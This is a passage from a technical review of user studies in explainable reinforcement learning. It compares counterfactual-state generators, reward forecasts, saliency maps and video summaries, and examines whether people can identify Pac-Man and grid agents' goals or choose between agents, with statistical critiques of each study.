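An earlier experiment offers some evidence of this broader kind. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues asked people to describe an agent in a simple strategy game. Participants saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent changed its behaviour when it expected to die, ten had seen saliency maps. If the four groups were of equal size and the maps made no difference, ten or more of the 15 would have seen maps about 15% of the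 time.

The reward bars also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. The agent was "paranoid", a fault in its value estimates that the researchers traced to its learning algorithm, which learns from the moves the agent makes while it is still exploring. All eight people who pointed out the fault had seen reward bars. On the same assumptions, that would happen by chance about once in 256 experiments. Because nobody had asked about the fault, these eight people can't have been picking the taller bar to match a question.

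## Testing counterfactual explanations on agents with different rewards

In 2023, Huber and colleagues trained three Pac-Man agents with different reward functions and used them to test counterfactual states. They wanted to know whether people could identify each agent's goal and then pick the right agent for a given purpose. With the blind Space Invaders agent, people could look for an object that never moved, but that doesn't help when agents differ only in their rewards.

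The blue-ghost agent had the game's standard rewards, in which blue ghosts are worth the most. The power-pill agent earned a reward only for eating power pills. The fear-ghosts agent earned 1 point for every step in which no ghost killed it, so it got no direct reward for eating anything. It also trained for twice as long as the other two and with a different algorithm, so its behaviour may not be due to its reward alone.

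### Actions as image styles

Huber and colleagues' method, GANterfactual-RL, treats each of an agent's actions as a style of image. All the frames in which the agent goes left form one style, and all those in which it goes right form another. To make a counterfactual state, the program translates a frame from one style to the other, much as some image programs turn a horse into a zebra without changing the background. It builds on StarGAN, an existing design in which a single generator handles many styles.

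The generator $G$ takes a frame $s$ and a wanted action $a'$ and draws a new frame. A discriminator judges whether a frame comes from the real game and which action the agent would take in it. It learns to predict the action from the agent's recorded choices. If $a$ is the agent's original action, the generator learns to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} \;-\; \ln D\big(a' \mid G(s,a')\big) \;+\; 10\,\big\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a)\big\rVert_1$$

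The first term is small when the discriminator classifies the generated frame as real, and the second is small when it predicts that the agent would choose $a'$ there. For the third, the generator translates the generated frame back to the original action, and the program compares the result with the original frame. This term discourages needless changes because the generator would struggle to restore irrelevant details it had altered.

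The earlier generator by Olson and colleagues drew a picture to fit a new set of action probabilities, but its training didn't check which action the picture would produce. GANterfactual-RL adds this check and needs only the agent's frames and actions, not access to its network. However, the check relies on a discriminator that only imitates the agent. When Huber and colleagues fed the pictures to the real agents, the blue-ghost agent took the intended action for 59% of them, the power-pill agent for 49% and the fear-ghosts agent for 46%. The earlier generator's rates were 28%, 20% and 20%, and choosing among the five actions at random would give 20%. The new method is clearly better, but around half of its pictures are still wrong about what the agent would do.

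Some of the improvement came from preparing the training frames. The researchers collected about 400,000 per agent, made the agent move at random a fifth of the time for variety, and discarded the frames with random moves. They then removed duplicates and evened out the number of frames per action. Without these steps, the blue-ghost agent's rate fell from 59% to 45%. The fear-ghosts agent had only 40,580 frames left, compared with more than 230,000 for each of the others. This may be why its pictures left only 45% of pixel values unchanged, compared with 73% and 70% for the others.

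### Naming what matters to an agent

Participants saw five frames per agent, chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, along with the agent's action in each. Two groups could also move a slider that gradually turned each frame into a counterfactual state, made by either the old generator or the new one. For each agent, participants ticked up to two of six objects that they thought mattered most to its strategy. They earned a point if they ticked the object that the agent's reward function favoured and no other object except, optionally, Pac-Man.

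| Group | Participants | Average points out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 | 0.80 |
| Earlier generator | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

Someone who ticked one object at random for each agent would average 0.5. The GANterfactual-RL group did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.001) and the group with the earlier generator (p = 0.038).

Huber and colleagues also conclude that the earlier generator helped, but they did not test for this. They expected its pictures to mislead people, so they ran a one-sided test for harm, which gave p = 0.953. A one-sided test for benefit would give about 0.05, and a two-sided test about 0.1, so the evidence that the generator helped is weak.

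The main result may be biased because the researchers excluded anyone who never looked at a counterfactual state, which could only remove people from the two groups given them. For this or other reasons, the analysis left out seven of the 30 people recruited for the GANterfactual-RL group, but nobody from the group without explanations. The bias probably doesn't account for the whole gain, since even if all seven had scored zero, the group's average would have been 1.27, still well above 0.80.

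The scoring was also strict. The answer "power pills and blue ghosts" received no credit, although it reasonably describes the play of the blue-ghost agent, which must eat a power pill before it can eat a blue ghost. The answer key is also correct only if the standard rewards produce an agent that prioritizes blue ghosts. Septon and colleagues observed that an agent with similar rewards preferred normal pills. Counting where the blue-ghost agent's points came from would show whether it does prioritize blue ghosts.

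After the first task, the group without explanations gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.20 in the group that used the earlier generator (p = 0.004). The GANterfactual-RL group learned the most but was also less satisfied than the group without explanations. The published test was one-sided, for higher satisfaction in the GANterfactual-RL group, and gave p = 0.996, so the reverse test would give about 0.004. Some participants complained about visual errors in the pictures.

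### Choosing an agent for a purpose

In the second task, people saw the agents in pairs, with the same frames and explanations as before and the descriptions they had written themselves. They chose which agent should play for them if they wanted more points, and which if they wanted to survive longer. The answer key came from 50 games by each agent:

| Agent | Average score | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
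| Blue-ghost | 2,035.6 points | 708 steps |
| Power-pill | 1,488 points | 696 steps |
| Fear-ghosts | 944.4 points | 6,490 steps |

The answer key depends on what the agents achieved, not on what their designers rewarded. For someone who wants points, the power-pill agent is the right choice over the fear-ghosts agent, even though it received no reward for most of the points it scored. The researchers were left with five questions after dropping the one about whether the blue-ghost or the power-pill agent survives longer. Those agents' survival times, 708 and 696 steps, were too close to give a clear answer.

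Neither kind of counterfactual state helped. The one-sided p-value for an advantage of GANterfactual-RL over no explanation was 0.852, so if anything, GANterfactual-RL did worse than no explanation.

Huber and colleagues suggest that people understood the agents but misjudged the game. Many people assume that a player who survives longer will collect more points, but the fear-ghosts agent survives about nine times as long as the blue-ghost agent and scores less than half as much. A participant who fully understood all three agents but held this belief would answer both survival questions correctly and get both points questions about the fear-ghosts agent wrong. If they guessed on the remaining question, they would average 2.5 out of 5, the same as if they had guessed every answer. The task therefore can't distinguish a person who understood the agents but not how Pac-Man awards points from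 a person who didn't understand the agents at all.

### Counterfactual states that the agent can reach

A second study removed most of that difficulty by asking about preferences that need little knowledge of the game. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, also proposed a different way of finding counterfactual states. They object that two scenes can look almost the same and yet be many moves apart, or impossible to get between. Their program starts from the actual state and searches through sequences of actions for a state in which the agent would take the wanted action. It scores each sequence on three penalties:

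- Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions itself.
- Stochastic certainty is 1 minus the probability that the agent will take the wanted action on arrival, since the environment may change on the way.

The program adds the three with equal weight and shows the user the state with the lowest total.

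The test environment was a 5-by-5 grid in which the agent must shoot a dragon. The agent can shoot along a row or column if nothing stands between it and the dragon. Trees and walls block the middle of the grid, and the agent can chop them down, with a larger penalty for walls. They may also reappear. In the basic version, each action carries a 1-point penalty and shooting the dragon earns 10 points.

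Gajcin and Dusparic fully trained two agents, each on a different reward function. Agent A favors low-penalty routes and walks around walls, while Agent B favors finishing quickly and chops through them. The paper describes these preferences but doesn't give the reward values, so readers can't tell how much the two functions differ.

Suppose a wall stands between the agent and the dragon, and a user asks why the agent didn't shoot. With invented probabilities and a limit of 20 actions, the penalties might be:

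| Agent and route | Reachability | Fidelity | Certainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A walks two squares around | 0.10 | 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| A chops the wall | 0.05 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B walks two squares around | 0.10 | 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92 | 0.10 | 1.12 |
| B chops the wall | 0.05 | 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The user would see agent A standing in a new place with the wall intact, while for agent B the wall would be gone. In principle, the user can learn from these pictures how the agents differ.

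When Gajcin and Dusparic compared the methods in this grid, all of RACCER's counterfactual states were possible under the rules and led to the wanted action. Of GANterfactual-RL's states, 76% were possible and 58% led to the wanted action. Part of RACCER's advantage is built in, because it moves only through states that the game can produce and discards any that don't change the action. GANterfactual-RL was also designed for images, not small grids. RACCER found no answer for about a quarter of the requests, most of which concerned actions that a well-trained agent would never take.

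### Good predictions and poor choices

The user study compared 58 people who saw GANterfactual-RL's explanations with 63 who saw RACCER's. For each agent, they studied ten states with the agent's action and two counterfactual states, one in which it would chop and one in which it would shoot. They then predicted its action in ten new states without help. The RACCER group was right 76.19% of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 70.94% (p = 0.0185), a difference of about one answer in 20.

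Every group received explanations, so the study can't show how much either method taught people. Some answers may have been easy to work out from the rules, for instance when the dragon was in plain view. The researchers had to change how they selected states because the usual method mostly produced states where the agent should shoot.

Participants next chose an agent for someone who wanted to keep costs low and for someone who wanted to finish fast. RACCER's group chose correctly 53.17% of the time (67 of 126 answers) and GANterfactual-RL's group 58.62% (68 of 116). The difference was not significant, and neither group did clearly better than guessing.

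Many people probably never noticed how the agents differed. Misjudging the game can hardly explain this result, because the questions named the exact preferences that differed. People who missed the difference could still predict well, because both agents presumably act alike wherever no wall is in the way. Suppose two of the ten test states for each agent involve a wall. A person who believes that both agents always chop gets all ten right for agent B and eight for agent A, which is 90% overall, but can only guess which agent is thrifty.

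So the two studies probably found the same gap for different reasons. To choose well between agents, people need to know how the agents differ and what that means for their purpose. Huber and colleagues' participants may not have known what the difference meant for their purpose, while Gajcin and Dusparic's may not have known how the agents differed. Someone who lacks either kind of knowledge can still have a good average score over many predictions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, had already warned against relying on such stand-in tasks. A better prediction test for choosing between agents would use only states where they act differently.

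Ratings did not reveal the problem. People rated RACCER's explanations as more useful (p = 0.0057), more complete (p = 0.0095) and more detailed (p = 0.0190), but not as more trustworthy, reliable or actionable. With a standard correction for the questionnaire's seven ratings, only the difference in usefulness would remain significant.

### What one altered frame can show

A counterfactual state concerns one decision, while a preference shows up across many. Suppose an agent goes left towards a blue ghost five moves away instead of right to a pill on the next square. In the counterfactual state, the ghost has gone and the agent turns right. Ignoring everything else on the screen, and with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent prefers the ghost if

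$$0.9^4 \times \text{ghost} > \text{pill}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \text{ghost} > 1.52 \times \text{pill}$$

An agent would produce this picture whether it valued the ghost at 2 pills or at 200. If the ghost were 20 moves away, the same behaviour would show that the agent values it at 7.4 pills or more. Each frame gives one such bound, and the viewer has to combine several to judge how strong the preference is. Five frames per agent may be too few, and they may not be the informative ones.

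The picture also leaves out causes that are not on the screen. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022), a survey, criticises both image generators for this. It lists an agent's goals, its preferences among objectives, its expectations and unexpected events as other causes of a decision. A passenger in a robot taxi that takes a long route may need to know which goal the taxi is pursuing, and changing the street scene will not show that. The survey proposes other forms of counterfactual, such as "had the agent preferred speed to safety, it would have followed a different plan".

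An explanation can also show what happens after a different action, but this does not always help. Amitai and colleagues found that when they picked moments by the gap between Q-values, their simulated cars returned to their original path right after the forced action, so the two futures looked nearly identical. *ACTER* (2024) presented sequences of past actions that would have prevented a car crash, but these did not make non-experts better at diagnosing and correcting the failure. The task required people to connect several states and actions with the outcome.

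### Related tests since 2025

A 2025 study by Solomon and colleagues used a similar choice task, also with agents that had different reward weights, but showed people side-by-side demonstrations instead of counterfactual states. Its results show that an explanation can suit one situation and fail in general. When an update helped on the board that people had just corrected, those who watched both agents on that board recognised the better one 89.8% of the time, against 77.7% for those who saw the board with the largest difference. But the first group was much worse at spotting updates that did harm across many boards. Towers and colleagues also used the Pac-Man agents with different rewards, but asked people to name the whole goal.

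In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), people saw an earlier state from which the agent would have taken the action they wanted, and this helped them identify what in the environment had caused a failure. They did not have to choose between agents. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals for a program that estimates house prices, which is not a reinforcement-learning agent. It measured people's understanding separately from their choice to rely on the program or on themselves. Explanations that gave a range of values improved both compared with no explanation, while those that gave a single value did not. Understanding and choice can therefore improve together, at least when people are choosing whether to rely on one system.

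GANterfactual-RL and RACCER were compared again in August 2026, when Gajcin and colleagues applied them to an agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated hire scheme. GANterfactual-RL needed many hours of training, after which it produced an explanation in under a millisecond. Only 82% of its states were possible, though (a state is impossible if, for example, a station has more bicycles than it can hold). All of RACCER's states were possible, but the original version took 191 seconds per explanation and a faster version took about 35. The researchers explained only one agent and ran no user study, so it remains unknown whether either method would help an operator choose between two agents.

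## Asking people which goal a Ms. Pac-Man agent was trained on

Huber and colleagues asked participants to name the objects that mattered to an agent, and inferred from the answers whether participants had understood its goal. A goal identification test is more direct. People see an explanation, then choose from a short list the reward function they think the agent learned from.

### Hunting or eating

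In an early test of this kind, people chose between only two goals. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) trained two agents in a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost and one pill. The HUNT agent's goal was to eat the ghost, which it could do only after eating the pill, and it earned nothing for food. The EAT agent's goal was to eat all the food. It earned nothing for the ghost and lost points for eating the pill.

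The explanation method, SSX, looks for intermediate goals. It collects the game positions reachable within eight moves and finds the most likely route between each pair under the agent's policy. It then groups positions that likely routes connect. In each group, it picks a few "strategic states" that many of the routes out of the group pass through. When Luss and colleagues tried SSX on a grid of four rooms, the groups nearly matched the rooms and the strategic states were the doorways. In Pac-Man, people saw rows of game boards, and each row ended in a strategic state on a pink background.

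The rival method, VIPER, approximates a policy with a decision tree. Luss and colleagues drew each rule in the tree as three boards showing where Pac-Man, the ghost and the pill might be when the rule applied. For each method, participants with technical backgrounds answered ten questions with "Hunt", "Eat" or "Unclear". The researchers received 37 responses and removed five that looked like duplicates.

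People were significantly more accurate with SSX (p = 0.01). They also rated it higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding.

Some of the difference in accuracy may come from the "Unclear" option, which people chose for more than 25% of the decision-tree questions and less than 5% of the SSX questions. If the study counted "Unclear" as wrong and people guessed all their other answers, rates of exactly 25% and 5% would give scores of 37.5% with the decision tree and 47.5% with SSX, a gap of ten points without any understanding. The survey also didn't include boards picked at random, so it can't show how much the choice of strategic states helped.

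### The case for questions with right answers

In January 2025, Gyevnar and Towers argued that researchers should judge an explanation by its actionability, meaning what people can do with it. Participants' ratings of an explanation may depend on who they are and how the questions are worded, and researchers often treat good ratings as proof of success without testing whether the explanation serves its purpose. User studies of any kind are uncommon in this field. Towers and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Milani and colleagues that found them in only 16 of 74 papers.

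For people who want to debug an agent, Gyevnar and Towers compare four questions that have checkable answers:

| Question | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| What will the agent do next? | Suits any environment and is easy to check | May be easy to guess, and explains little about long plans |
| What is its overall goal? | Easy to score | Needs several reward functions and an agent trained on each |
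| What is its next sub-goal? | Explains more of a long task | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| What change to the scene would change its action? | Suits any environment and is easy to check | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computing |

Researchers can also measure how long people take to answer, although these times are noisy. For people who work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how well the team does its task and how often its members get in each other's way.

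Gyevnar and Towers use the term "goal prediction" for asking people what an agent's overall goal is. Researchers write $N$ reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$ for one environment and train a policy $\pi_{R_i}$ on each. A participant sees a state $s$ and an explanation $E$ of what one of these policies does there, then picks the policy's goal from $N$ descriptions in ordinary language. Random guessing is right $1/N$ of the time. In their example, the goal of a soldier in a small world of farmers and skeletons might be to protect a villager, to only kill skeletons, or to die as soon as possible.

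The explanation must not state the goal, since that would give away the answer. This rules out some explanations that would be useful in practice, and labelled reward bars nearly state the goal. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, or only a description of the agent's next action, to show how well people can identify the goal without an explanation.

### Four goals in one maze

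In October 2025, Towers and colleagues published a goal identification study with 100 participants. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, a doctoral thesis, reports the same study in more detail. The four agents played Ms. Pac-Man with different reward functions:

| Goal | Reward | How often the reward comes |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot | Every two or three steps |
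| Eat power pills and ghosts | +1 for each power pill or blue ghost | Every 20 to 30 steps |
| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive | Every step |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive | Every step |

The researchers wanted goals that produced visibly different play, were easy for people to understand, and ranged from intuitive to counterintuitive. They included "lose a life" because someone debugging an agent has to recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player.

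Each agent trained for 10 million steps with a standard form of deep Q-learning, and a game ended when the agent lost a life. Ms. Pac-Man always starts the same way, so to vary the starting points, an ordinary agent played the first 100 to 400 steps of the "lose a life" agent's training games.

The reward functions differ, but the behaviour they encourage overlaps. An agent trained to eat every dot also has to stay alive. The "survive" agent should eat a power pill when ghosts are close, because blue ghosts can't kill it. The "lose a life" agent should stay away from blue ghosts until they turn dangerous again. Until then, it may look like an agent trained to avoid ghosts.

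### Four explanations of a single moment

Every question showed one frame of the game and explained one agent's decision there. The study compared four methods:

- The similar-moment video shows what the agent did after an earlier moment that resembled the current one. The program finds the moment by comparing compressed records of the activity inside the agent's network.
- The reward forecast is a bar chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps, with a short summary by the language model GPT-4o.
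- The saliency map uses SARFA, Puri and colleagues' method, to highlight what most influenced the next action.
- The next-action description states in words what the agent is about to do. It served as the baseline.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, introduced the forecasting method. Reward decomposition splits a Q-value by kind of reward, while this method splits it by time:

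$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[R_t]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}]+\dots+\gamma^{39}\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+39}]+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ge 40}\gamma^i R_{t+i}\Big]$$

Here $R_{t+i}$ is the reward $i$ steps from now, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average the agent expects after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The network learns each term separately, and the last term covers all rewards beyond the forecast. When Towers retrained existing Atari agents to produce such forecasts, the agents came close to their original scores.

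The researchers used 20 frames, five from each agent's play. Pairing each frame with each of the four agents and four methods gave 320 questions. Each participant answered 16 questions, four for each method, and every question received five answers. The participants were native English speakers in Britain and North America. They received £5 each and took a median of 14 minutes.

### How often people named the right goal

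Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The overall figures in this table are the published ones, and those for each goal come from the counts in the thesis, with about 100 answers behind each:

| Explanation | All goals | Eat dots | Power pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-moment video | 53.0% | 41% | 69% | 58% | 45% |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 31% | 32% | 26% | 50% |
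| Next action | 28.7% | 25% | 18% | 46% | 26% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 26% | 21% | 27% | 16% |

Videos were the only method with which participants did significantly better than guessing for every goal. With videos, 44 of the 100 participants got at least three of their four questions right, compared with nine or fewer for each of the other methods. About five in 100 would do so by guessing. The most common mistake, made 46 times compared with 41 correct answers, was to think the dot-eating agent was pursuing power pills and ghosts. An agent clearing dots from the maze will also run into power pills, so a short clip can easily give that impression.

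The 46% for "survive" with next-action descriptions looks like a success, but people simply liked that answer. They also chose it for 98 of the 300 questions about agents with other goals, or 33%. A chi-squared test on the published counts gives p ≈ 0.17, so there is no clear evidence that people's answers depended on the agent's goal at all. (This test treats all 400 answers as independent, although each participant gave four.)

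Towers looked for an explanation in the agents' actions and found that agents with different goals shared the same best action in nine of the 20 frames. Nobody can use a single action to distinguish two agents that would both take it. But if exactly two agents shared the action in each of those frames, someone who reasoned perfectly would still average about 89%, so shared actions cannot account for a score near 29%. Most of the difficulty must come from working out which goal would lead to a given action.

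For the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues conclude that people consistently mistook each goal for one particular other goal, because people and networks disagree about which features matter. The counts provide little support for this, since the same chi-squared test gives p ≈ 0.2. The participants may have been guessing, with a mild reluctance to choose "lose a life".

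### What the minus sign gave away

The reward forecasts owe most of their advantage over guessing to one goal. "Lose a life" is the only goal with negative rewards, so its bars point down and all the others point up. As Towers and colleagues note, people could identify it from the sign alone. They got it right in 51 of 101 answers, or 50.5%. For the other three goals, the rate was

$$\frac{31+31+27}{100+97+102}=\frac{89}{299}\approx 29.8\%$$

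This seems slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing, but 33% is a fairer comparison, because someone who saw that the rewards were positive could rule out "lose a life" and guess among the other three goals. Most people did rule it out, choosing it in only 24 of the 299 answers. Of the other 275 answers, 89 (32%) were right. People seem to have learned nothing about the goal from the forecasts except the sign of the rewards.

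A participant who used only the sign would be right every time for "lose a life" and a third of the time for the other goals. That would average 50%, nearly the same as the average for the videos. The actual average was much lower because participants got "lose a life" wrong about half the time, despite the minus sign.

The charts for the dot-eating and "survive" agents may have looked partly alike. Eating a dot every two or three steps earns an average of 0.33 to 0.5 points per step, and surviving earns 0.5. The next few dots appear as separate spikes, but the timing of later dots is less certain, so the forecast spreads each point over several steps. The far end of a dot-eating chart could therefore resemble the flat chart of the "survive" agent. People mistook the "survive" agent for the dot-eating agent 42 times and recognised it 27 times.

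Similar charts cannot fully explain the wrong answers. The chart for the agent trained to get power pills and ghosts shows only one or two expected rewards in 40 steps, so it should be easy to recognise, but only 32% of answers were right. The comments Towers collected suggest that many people didn't understand the format. One participant "hadn't got a clue how to read the charts".

A different reward function would have removed the giveaway. If the agent had earned 1 point for losing a life and nothing otherwise, its rewards would have been positive, like the other agents', and the discount factor would still have given it an incentive to die quickly.

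### Confident answers were seldom better

After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. After finishing with a method, they also rated how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Right when confident or very confident | Right otherwise | Average understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-moment video | 154 of 271 (57%) | 59 of 129 (46%) | 3.56 |
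| Reward forecast | 66 of 180 (37%) | 74 of 220 (34%) | 3.01 |
| Next action | 61 of 220 (28%) | 54 of 180 (30%) | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 45 of 188 (24%) | 46 of 212 (22%) | 3.23 |

With the videos, people's confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Across the other three methods, people felt confident or very confident about nearly half of their answers, but they were right in 29% of those and 28% of the rest.

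Ratings of understanding were no better a guide to accuracy. The next-action description was rated almost as highly as the video, although people were right about half as often with it. The reward forecasts had the second-highest accuracy but the lowest ratings. The video came first on both measures, but ranking the other three methods by their ratings would have put them in the wrong order.

Towers and colleagues say that accuracy fell as confidence rose for the next-action description, but this trend depends on small groups at the two ends of the confidence scale. People were right in five of the nine answers they were very unconfident about (56%) and ten of the 48 they were very confident about (21%). Accuracy at the three levels in between was 29% or 30%.

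The thesis also compares participants' average confidence with their accuracy. The correlation was 0.159, which for 100 people is not clearly different from zero. A real connection could be hard to detect, because 16 questions measure a person's ability poorly. Scores ran from one to nine right answers, and luck alone would have spread them from about one to about ten if everyone had been equally able.

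Two studies outside reinforcement learning found the same gap between confidence and accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer. Adding an explanation did not raise accuracy further, even though people had become more confident.

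### What may have lowered the scores

Towers and colleagues admit that four questions per method is very few. This is a serious problem for judging individuals, but less so for comparing methods. With 400 answers per method, the margin of error is roughly five percentage points, and the video leads the forecast by 18.

They also regret not including attention checks after the introductory questions. Some participants may well have rushed, since the average time per question fell from over 30 seconds at the start to about 15 at the end, though accuracy barely changed. People who spent longer overall did better, with a correlation of 0.325. The paper describes this as weak and reports that slower participants were not significantly more accurate, but a correlation that large among 100 people would arise by chance only about once in a thousand studies. More careful participants might therefore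 have scored higher. People who understood the task may also have been more willing to spend time on it.

The agents sometimes made moves that didn't suit their goals. One participant wondered whether an agent was trying to avoid the ghosts "but was just a little bit rubbish". The paper doesn't report how many dots each agent ate or how long it survived, so readers can't check how well each one pursued its goal. With those counts, the researchers could have separated questions where the explanation failed from questions where the agent played badly for its goal. To improve the agents, they suggest stronger algorithms and up to 200 million training steps.

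Some explanations were also confusing. Participants complained that the next-action description gave the agent's move as up or right when a wall was in the way. The game ignores such moves, but the survey left this out.

People had to infer a long-term goal from one moment, a limit that the paper does not list. A saliency map of one decision, or the word "left", may be accurate and still fit all four goals. The video covers many decisions, which gave it a large advantage in this test. SARFA was designed to explain a single action, so its low score is weak evidence about its value for that purpose.

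It is also unclear how much the search for a similar moment contributed to the videos' success. No group watched the agent play on from the frame in question, which is easy to arrange in a video game and may reveal just as much. The video and the forecast were the researchers' own methods, and both concern what happens next, which suits a question about goals. A comparison by another team, with plain video as a baseline, would be more convincing.

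### Did earlier studies find the same?

Towers and colleagues say they know of two earlier user studies that tested whether people could understand an agent's long-term aims, those by Septon and colleagues and by Huber and colleagues. They claim that both studies and their own found that people performed poorly despite high confidence, and that ratings had little or no connection with accuracy. They do not mention a study by Luss and colleagues, which is closer to theirs than the other two are.

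The claim about poor performance doesn't fit the earlier results well. Huber and colleagues report that people who saw the reward bars in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* earned about 60% of the maximum score, and that the best group in their own study earned about half. Both results are well above chance, unlike most of the results from 2025.

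Huber and colleagues asked about satisfaction rather than confidence, so they did not find high confidence either. The best-supported part of the claim is that ratings are a poor guide to accuracy, since satisfaction did not track understanding in either of the earlier studies. Luss and colleagues' result is a partial exception, because their participants preferred the method that helped them more.

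Septon and Huber's tasks were also easier, which makes the percentages hard to compare. Their participants saw at least five moments from an agent's play before judging it, while Towers and colleagues' participants saw only one. Septon's participants chose which of two rewards an agent prioritized, but Towers and colleagues misdescribe the task as choosing the better of two agents.

### Goal tests and ratings in 2026

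Towers's thesis outlines a public competition in which researchers would submit explanation methods and test them on the same agents with the same kind of survey. So far, new work on reinforcement learning has mostly kept to older measures. *ReShap* (November 2026) asks people to work out an agent's next action from a simplified version of its policy and to rate how much they trust the agent. *CausalXRL* (October 2026) assesses explainability through ratings of statements such as "The explanations helped you understand what the agents were doing." Its diagrams of cause and effect in particular situations averaged 4.63 out of 5 on that statement. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people also gave fairly high ratings for understanding to a method with which they identified the agent's goal at close to chance accuracy.

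The recent study most similar to the goal identification test, *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), concerns language models. In it, 20 people looked at sets of four prompts with a model's responses and chose which of four objectives best described the pattern. Another language model read the same responses and wrote three plausible wrong options, which should make it harder to find the answer from a superficial clue like the minus sign. An explanation method selected the examples for half of the 400 judgments, and the researchers drew the examples for the other half at random. The Ms. Pac-Man study had no such comparison for its videos. The statistical test compares the share of correct answers with the 25% expected from guessing. It treats the judgments as independent even though each person made about 20 of them, so it may overstate how certain the result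 is.

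## How the agent designs compare and where they can mislead

The table lists the main cases in order of date.

| Agents | What the researchers changed | Does it show in ordinary play? | Do the scores match? | Question for viewers | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, three lengths of training (2018) | Number of training games | Yes, as lower skill | No | Which agent should play for you? | Average score |
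| Breakout, hint pixels (2018) | Whether extra pixels showed the expert's move | No | Roughly: both at human level or above | Which agent is more robust, and what does it use? | The setting |
| Frogger, high-vision and fear-water (2020) | Sight in one; river penalty and starting Q-values in the other | Yes | No | Where does it spend time and need practice, and how good is it? | Counts from 2,000 test games |
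| Frogger, LimitedVision and Mid-range (2021) | Sight in one; amount of training in the other | At some moments | With each other, but not with the Expert | Which agent plays better? | Average score in ten games |
| Space Invaders, blind to its ship (2021) | Whether the agent could see its ship | Hardly | Nearly | Which agent has the fault, and what can't it see? | The setting |
| Ms. Pac-Man, three rewards (2021) | Reward function | Yes | No | What is its strategy, and which agent should play for you? | A key written before the study; average score |
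| Motorway drivers (2022) | Reward weights | In part | Not comparable | Which of two rewards does it put first? | Size of each reward |
| Ms. Pac-Man, weighted rewards (2022) | Reward weights | In part | Not comparable | Which of two rewards does it put first? | Actions and Q-values over full games |
| Ms. Pac-Man, three rewards (2023) | Reward function; for one agent, also algorithm and length of training | Yes | No | Which object matters most, and which agent suits a purpose? | Reward function; average score and survival |
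| Dragon grid (2023) | Reward function | Only near obstacles | Not reported | What will it do next, and which agent suits a purpose? | The agent's own action; reward function |
| Ms. Pac-Man, four goals (2025) | Reward function | Yes, by design | Not comparable | Which goal did it learn? | Reward function |

### Visible and hidden limitations

Anyone who watched the fear-water agent for long enough would notice that it never crosses the river. A study of such an agent therefore tests whether a summary can convey behaviour quickly, and the natural comparison is randomly selected play of the same length. The two Breakout agents play alike, so watching for longer doesn't show whether an agent uses the hint pixels. A study of such agents tests whether an explanation reveals what information an agent uses, and people who see only ordinary video should do no better than guessing.

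Some limitations show only in particular situations, so the choice of clips matters a great deal. LimitedVision looks normal until a car comes near, and the two dragon hunters probably behave alike until a wall is in the way. If one clip in 50 shows the difference, five random clips have about a 10% chance of including it (1 − 0.98⁵). A method that finds the right moments will easily beat randomly chosen clips, even if its clips explain nothing further.

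How the agents differ can also favour one type of explanation. Towers and colleagues chose goals that lead to visibly different play, which favours videos, but videos have no such advantage with the blind Space Invaders agent.

Researchers can make a limitation look more hidden than it is by showing only successful games. Olson and colleagues picked videos in which each agent cleared all the enemies and dodged every bullet, so their finding that viewers could barely tell the agents apart applies only to one successful game by each. If the blind agent has a characteristic way of losing, these videos would not have shown it.

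### One change at a time

Greydanus and colleagues had the cleanest control, because both of their new Breakout agents saw extra pixels and only the information in those pixels differed. If the control agent had seen no extra pixels, a critic could have objected that saliency maps highlight anything that flickers.

Several other designs, including the fear-water agent, changed more than one thing at once. Researchers who want to study two changes need four agents: one with neither change, one with both, and one with each change alone.

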